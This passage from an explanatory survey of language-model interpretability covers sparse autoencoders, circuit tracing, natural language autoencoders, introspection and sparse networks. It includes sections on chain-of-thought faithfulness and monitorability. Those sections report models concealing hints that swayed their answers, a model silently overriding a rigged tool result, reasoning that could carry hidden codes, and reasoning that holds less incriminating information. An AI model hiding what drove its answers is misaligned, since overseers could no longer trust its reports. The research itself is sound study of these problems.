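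$$\mathcal{L}=\Bigl\|h-\sum_j z_jd_j\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Suppose $h$ is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "birth year", (0, 1) for "composer" and (0.71, 0.71) for "composer's birth year". The first two directions, each at strength 2, rebuild $h$ exactly, as does the third alone at strength 2.83. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.28, so the loss is lower with the combined feature. The combined feature may be easier to read, but the network might still process the two parts separately.

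People or language models label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. They can test the label by changing the feature's strength, rebuilding the vector and running the rest of the network. In one test, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit changes only the country, the network's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

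Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features by using artificial vectors generated from 3,200 known directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

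One study compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The restricted versions scored nearly the same as the ordinary ones on how accurately a label predicted a feature's activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

The "close to random" directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which left room for learning. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a turn of that size is enough to point a direction noticeably toward something useful. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Freezing them barely changed how well a single feature could identify a concept, probably because a dictionary with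 tens of thousands of features will contain some good matches by chance.

Shi and colleagues reply that the frozen versions still learn thresholds and other settings, and that trained autoencoders beat them on some tests, such as controlling the part of a network that works out who receives something in a sentence. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a random dictionary with 131,072 entries to match biomedical terms. The random dictionary did worse than the network's unprocessed vectors, while learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict against the method.

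The features also depend on the random numbers at the start of training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that two runs on the same data shared only about 30% of their features. A list of features from one run is therefore not a unique inventory of what the network represents, though both runs could have found real features if the network has more features than one dictionary can hold. The same paper cites evidence that ordinary probes do better than probes built on these features, so someone who already knows what to look for may not need an autoencoder.

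### From features to a circuit

Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activity but not how it leads to activity in the next layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that each feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear step, so tracing the links between features quickly becomes unmanageable. They instead used transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a larger set of features that are mostly inactive.

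Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature contribute directly to all later layers. If $h^{\ell}$ is the vector entering the MLP at layer $\ell$, the features' activity $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=f(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}a^{k}$$

The function $f$ sets activity below a threshold to zero, and the $W$ are tables of learned weights. Training reduces the difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the MLP's real output, with a penalty for activity. Researchers can then trace one output word as follows:

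1. Run the original network on a prompt and record the active features, about a hundred for each token.
2. Keep the original attention weights, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The rebuilt calculation now gives exactly the original scores.
3. Calculate the strength of every link. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s\to t}$ on feature $t$, the link's strength is $a_s w_{s\to t}$. With an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5, for example, $s$ adds 3 to the input of $t$.
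4. Remove the features and links that contribute least to the output word.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. Change some of the features in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One of their graphs shows how a small model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general, while features for Jordan raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Suppressing either group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group, as the graph predicted. A graph for "1810" might similarly separate the features that indicate that the answer is a year from those that identify Chopin.

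### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected to find that the model improvised until it reached the last word, and only then combined the rhyme with the subject. Instead, the graph led back to the line break:

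```
"it", at the end of the first line
  -> features for rhymes with "it"
  -> features for "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break
  -> features for saying "rabbit", just before the last word
  -> "rabbit"
```

The features for "rabbit" also affected the middle of the line. They promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helps explain why the model wrote "like".

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" from another poem, the line ended in "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

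The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the printed examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

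The interventions are good evidence that activity at the line break can determine the rest of the line. The 70% measures how often an inserted word took effect, not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

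They also estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly these successes. They write that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Results from other models vary, so the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku does not establish how language models in general write verse. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of having planned the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights, but found little evidence that the planned rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. In *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for words like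 "night" was also active at the line break in Gemma2 9B, while a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not.

### Where a graph can mislead

Circuit tracing explains a replacement for the network, so a graph can be wrong about the network even when the replacement produces the same output. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for a small 18-layer model without the corrections in step 2, it chose the same next token as the model only 50% of the time. They had left out the easiest tokens, so the figure is lower than it would be on ordinary text. The corrections restore the original output, but nobody can interpret them, and the replacement may still reach that output in a different way.

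Suppose the real network works in two steps, from "Chopin" to "composer born in 1810" and then to "1810". Since a transcoder feature can write directly to later layers, the replacement might link "Chopin" to each result separately. The graph would then contain the right features but not show that the second result depends on the first.

Researchers test the graphs on the original network, where the predicted effects mostly occurred. Some of these tests are less informative than others, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the early layers fixed while they change a feature, so some effects on other features have to match the graph by construction. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the new endings of the couplets, which are better evidence than the graph itself.

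Attention is a more serious omission for data-to-text. The method copies the attention weights from the original run, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a prompt gives the birth years of both Chopin and Clara Schumann, a graph could trace "1810" to Chopin's birth year without explaining why an attention head used that fact instead of the other one.

A graph also covers only one word after one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find links that hold across prompts by reading the transcoder's weights directly, but many of the strongest links were between features that are never active together. Adjusting for how often features occur together made the links easier to interpret, and the approach worked well for adding small numbers. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended circuit tracing,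 and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published their work.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Someone could give an oracle the vector at "in" and ask which year the model is about to write. But the oracle is itself a neural network and may guess. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

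Natural language autoencoders do not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy takes a vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The second, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. They trained the pair to reduce the average error:

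$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

This loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To keep the language ordinary, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts. The finished systems reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this share only slightly, so the information seems to be mainly in their meaning rather than in a hidden code.

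Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than 3.5 Haiku. In the description at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations at the line break, the next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

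This is weaker evidence of planning than the experiment on 3.5 Haiku, because the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers addressed that problem in a different task, where the instructions included a reward for even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. When they edited the description so that even numbers led to a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour in this task changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

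The method has also helped researchers find the cause of faulty text. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. References to that language appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote any of it, as if the user were a native speaker. The researchers therefore looked for training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found some.

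Another test closely resembles the one that changed Chopin's birth year to 1825. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A circuit graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" that was active when the model read the question influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. So researchers can sometimes tell whether a large model took a number from its input or produced it independently.

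Despite these results, the descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model has just read, and further training did not make this less common. Claims about the general subject were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they check by other means.

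*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more basic objection in its title. A description may correctly identify a representation of a rabbit in the activations without explaining what produced it or how it will affect the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method does not reveal the steps of a computation.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Training it for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

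### Compared with a rule trace

The rule-based program's log for "1810" and a circuit graph both link an input to an output word through named steps, but they differ greatly in what they cover and how much work they take:

| | Rule log for "1810" | Circuit graph for one word |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every rule, fact and template that produced the word | A partial account; pruning alone typically gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained |
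| Main omissions | Why someone wrote the rules, and why other rules did not fire | Why attention moved information, and whatever the transcoder missed |
| Names of the steps | Programmers chose them in advance | Researchers infer them from examples |
| Size | Four lines | Often hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, even after pruning |
| Human work | Seconds to read | A few hours for a prompt of tens of words |

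The estimate of a few hours comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) and excludes training the transcoder. "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." has at least eight tokens, counting the full stop. At three hours per token, a full set of graphs would take 24 hours of work, though neighbouring words would probably share some features. By comparison, the programmer who repaired Warczyński and colleagues' rules needed about three minutes per fault.

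Finding the circuit does not fix the output. As with knowledge editing, suppressing the features behind a wrong year could also affect other biographies, and a graph for one prompt does not show which ones.

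## Asking the model to explain its own text

Making a circuit graph for one word can take hours, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it wrote "1810" and get a reply in seconds, such as "I took the year from the facts you gave me." This reply is a justification after the fact, because the model writes it when the text already exists.

The other form of explanation comes before the answer. Language models do better on many tasks if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers give reasoning models extra training to do this at length. Given the two facts about Chopin, such a model might write "There is a birthplace and a birth year, and one sentence can cover both" before it writes the sentence.

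Both forms are easy to produce and written in plain language, and a justification needs no access to the weights or the training data. A justification also answers the reader's question, and the reader can ask another, as doctors could with MYCIN. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), about a quarter of the papers in a survey presented written reasoning as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

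### More generated text

MYCIN answered "why" questions from a record of the rules it had run, but a language model has no such record in words. It writes an explanation one token at a time, as it writes any other text, so it is likely to write "I took the year from the facts" wherever the year came from. If someone pasted in the rule-based program's sentence and asked the model why it had written that, the model would probably give much the same reply.

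The reply could still be true. While the model writes it, the attention heads can draw on the vectors at earlier positions, including the ones that produced "1810", so some information about that computation is available. But ordinary training doesn't require the model to use it. Madsen and colleagues make the same criticism of chains of thought, which may give a plausible reason that isn't tied to the computation behind the answer.

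A chain of thought has one advantage over a later justification. The model reads its own steps before it answers, so the steps can affect the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which the steps can be unfaithful anyway:

- The prompt alone already determines the answer, and the steps only justify it.
- The model needs the extra tokens to compute the answer, but the words in them don't describe what it computes.
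- The words carry a hidden code, for instance in the choice between synonyms, which affects the answer but which a human reader would miss.

No single test detects all three.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a supposed expert's opinion, to push a model toward a particular answer. The answers shifted, but the explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the cues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this experiment and a larger one from 2025, in which Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two early reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

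Those models are now old, but Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, using 498 questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

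Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment may account for much of the difference. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. I would not read much into any one of these percentages, and comparisons within the experiment are more useful. For example, models acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of false reminders that they had given the same answer before.

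Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the final answer and any justification in it may therefore miss something the model wrote in its reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a test closer to ordinary writing. They gave 15 open-weight models tasks such as advising on a county's vote about resettling refugees, along with information about the user's preferences. Sometimes the user's message summarized the preferences plainly. Other times the model had to infer them from raw emails or browsing history, or received the information through a software tool.

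They then counted how often the reasoning behind answers that followed the preference recorded a decision to do so. For every model, this was less common when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and it was also less common when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Data-to-text systems may well get their facts through tools, so tests that put the hint in the user's message could make the systems' reasoning look more complete than it is.

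An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short narrative must omit most of what a network computes. In their experiments with Llama-3 and Gemma-3, many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. With more tokens, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. But lack of space can't be the whole cause of the omissions, because Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones.

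Hint tests also become less useful if models stop following the hints. Anthropic has reported this about some of its models, although *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that the tests have lost their value.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

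In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written steps clearly affected that answer.

They mattered much less on other questions. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake:

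| Questions | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without the reasoning. On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it.

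If cutting a step changes the answer, the step had an effect, but the steps may not mention everything else that did. A model that follows its written algebra could also be influenced by the professor's hint without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the steps are false. The steps may describe a calculation that the model would have done anyway.

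Lanham and colleagues also tested for the other two failures on Davies and Bearman's list. Rewording the reasoning steps hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Replacing the steps with rows of dots gave no improvement over having no steps, so the extra tokens alone did not help.

On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one. The steps also mattered less for larger models and easier sums when the models solved addition problems. The way people ask can also make a difference. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that when a model split a question into subquestions, corrupting the reasoning changed its answers much more often.

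### When the model needs its steps

This dependence on difficulty is the best argument in favour of written reasoning. If a model can't reach an answer without writing the steps, those steps must contain at least some of the reasoning that produces it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard problems rather than a narrative of its thinking.

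*LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026) describes a test of this idea using simple hints, which gave the answer away, and complex hints, which needed some working out. Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than chance would explain, by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. This undisclosed following mostly disappeared with complex hints.

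However, the tasks that count as hard keep changing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 37 sets of problems that it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The model solved 77% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, but it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

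Astra also did better with meaningless extra text, unlike the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Gains on most other problems were small or absent, but the gain in mathematics suggests that Astra can use extra tokens for work that it doesn't write down.

Developers' own reports are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. As of October 2026, none of the three leading developers had published results from a test suite covering all three failures.

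When a current model writes a simple data-to-text sentence, it hardly needs to reason before copying "1810" from a short list of facts, so any reasoning it writes first is weak evidence of where the year came from. Written reasoning is stronger evidence when the model has to work something out, such as how many of 200 composers in a table died before the age of 40.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

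Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided planted hints. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of these predictions without it and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

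$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors and scores 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. This measure is a rough version of the agreement test for faithful explanations.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

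The test used questions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues describe extending it to free text as an open problem, so it doesn't yet give a score for an explanation of a biography.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 2 to 4 percentage points higher, so most of the useful information probably came from a sensible reading of the question rather than from any special access a model has to its own workings.

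Researchers disagree about whether such access exists. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe internal features and the effects of changing activations or inputs. They found that a model learned to explain itself better than other models, even more capable ones, learned to explain it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour or each other's. Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models.

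Even without special access, training can make some accounts more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues' models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and they improved on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

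### Reports of internal states

A more direct experiment changes something inside the network and asks the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then on some trials added the activation pattern for a concept, such as the idea of text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes report the injection and name the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the model also described the injected thought as unnaturally intense, which Lindsey thinks may be embellishment prompted by the question.

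*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four criteria, following Lindsey, for calling such a report introspective:

- It is accurate.
- Changing the internal state would change the report.
- The model does not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The report comes from a representation of the state, and not just from the state spilling over into words.

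The last two are the hardest to establish. If an injection for "bread" raises the scores of words about baking, a model could name the concept without having detected anything.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses the third criterion. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and only then asked about it. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not have found the answer there. Under some prompts, its responses still carried information about whether there had been an injection and which concept it was. The experiment does not settle the fourth criterion. Other work cited in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found that models can't reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual.

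It is also easier for a model to report that a concept is active than to explain why it wrote a particular word. To explain "1810", a model would have to report whether the year came from the facts it was given or from its training, and none of these injection experiments tested that.

### Treating the explanation as a guess

Checking whether the facts contain 1810 may expose an error in the text, but it doesn't confirm a model's explanation, such as "I took the year from the facts." A model's written reasoning is better evidence of what influenced its output than of what didn't. If the reasoning mentions the professor's opinion, that opinion may well have mattered, but leaving it out is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

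A model's explanation can be more useful as a guess to test. Attribution might trace the phrase "low price range" in a description of Cotto to "coffee shop" in the input without showing why. If asked, the model might answer that coffee shops are usually cheap. The developer could then change "coffee shop" to "expensive coffee shop" and see whether the phrase disappears.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks random numbers. A different model produced the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, then tested it by renaming them "a" and "b". The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

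Guesses of this kind can compete with methods that need far more resources. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined the four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used descriptions of activations to explain a model's behaviour, including the English questions that got Russian answers. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Someone would still have had to search the training data to confirm its guess about the Russian answers.

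## Neural generators designed to be interpretable, and what the design costs

The last four sections covered methods for explaining a finished network. Some researchers instead build networks so that people can read at least part of them from the start. They disagree about whether this has to make the network worse at its task.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models must be hard to interpret. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again within two years. The rules did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use. Rudin also argues that many different models often fit the data almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple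 one. Madsen and colleagues cite research that found such collections to be large in practice.

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. Text has no such columns, because the fourth word of a sentence could be anything and its meaning depends on the words around it. Decision-tree language models had to group words into sets, and the trees became harder to read as their predictions improved. Rudin's argument therefore leaves open whether an interpretable text generator can be as good as an opaque one.

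Some early designs kept a neural network but limited what it could do. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018) trained a network to learn templates from example texts. The templates were made of numbered segments, like those in the restaurant system described earlier. Wiseman, Backurs and Stratos (2021) built a generator that splices together pieces of texts written for similar inputs. Its output was about as good as that of strong systems of the time. A reader could see where each piece came from, but not why the network chose it.

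### Networks with very few connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. In their sparsest transformers, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one feature over many neurons.

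These networks predicted Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to choose what comes next in the first line of a loop, which depends on whether the line began with "for" or "while". The circuits they found were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks. Each circuit could do its task with every other part of the network fixed at its average value, and deleting the circuit while keeping the rest of the network badly damaged performance on that task.

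The simplest circuit they describe closes a quotation. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has only nine connections, and it works like this:

1. Two neurons near the start of the network respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
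2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the end of the text is always about the same positive number, so it attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value from the opening mark to the end of the text. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

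Suppose the text so far has four tokens, and the query and key give invented scores of 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of the others. The attention formula gives the opening mark a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%. If the mark's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98, and the network closes the quotation with the matching mark.

This explanation resembles the rule-based program's log for "1810" because each step does one thing that a person can name. The main difference is that the researchers had to work out the names afterwards. They spent roughly a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

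Another circuit shows how such an explanation can help predict a network's errors. This circuit determines whether a list in the code gets one closing bracket or two. The network has a signal that marks opening brackets, averages it over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the network should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two.

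Gao and colleagues found that it did. They could also make it write two closing brackets for a simple list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment earlier in the code. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. These errors are strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted them on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

### The price of sparse weights

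When Gao and colleagues kept a network's total size fixed and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits became simpler and its predictions became worse. When they made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both improved. A developer can therefore make a network more readable by enlarging it instead of sacrificing accuracy, at least at this scale.

However, the sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability, partly because their few nonzero weights are scattered and AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other work. The researchers expect better software to help, but they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable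 models. They also have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the network readable.

More training did not solve the problem either. It improved the networks' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

A small circuit can also be hard to find in the network around it. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Someone who did not already know the circuit's purpose would probably struggle to trace it. The equivalent parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections, nine of which the circuit uses, but some of those parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of these networks' computation remain uninterpreted.

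Sparse networks might still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary network, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, and translated that change into the ordinary network's activations. The ordinary network became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. OpenAI describes two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse networks, which are to extract circuits from existing networks and to find more efficient training methods.

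These tasks are all quite different from writing a biography, because both possible answers were known in advance and the networks had learned only Python code.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept layer leaves most of the network as it is but makes the prediction pass through a list of concepts with human-readable names. In their survey of interpretable designs, Yutong Gao and colleagues describe strict versions, in which the prediction depends on nothing else. These versions can lose any information the list does not cover. A strict layer with the concepts "composers" and "dates of birth" could lead a generator to write a year, but it could not distinguish 1810 from 1811. Hybrid designs add a side channel to carry information the concepts miss.

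Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, is a hybrid with about 8 billion weights and 33,732 named concepts. To make the list, Madsen and colleagues had a language model write tags for 44 million short passages, then grouped the resulting tags, about 500 million in all, into concepts. They trained another model to label the rest of the training text. In a blind test, people saw words characteristic of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The names evidently make sense to readers, but this test does not show that the trained network uses each concept as its name suggests.

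Steerling also writes in an unusual way. In the benchmark tests, it started with a block of 64 blanks and repeatedly filled in the one it was most confident about, so it could write "1810" before "born". For each blank, an ordinary transformer produces a vector $h$, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, from 0 to 1, and $K_i$ is its learned vector. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the network forms during training. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the concepts leave out. Since the logit of a token $y$ is $h\cdot W_y$, it splits in the same way:

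$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The earlier example with a vocabulary of four tokens had $h=(2,1)$, with the vectors (2, 1) for "1810" and (1, 2) for "Poland". Suppose the layer splits $h$ like this:

| Part of $h$ | Vector | Adds to "1810" | Adds to "Poland" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept, "dates of birth" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
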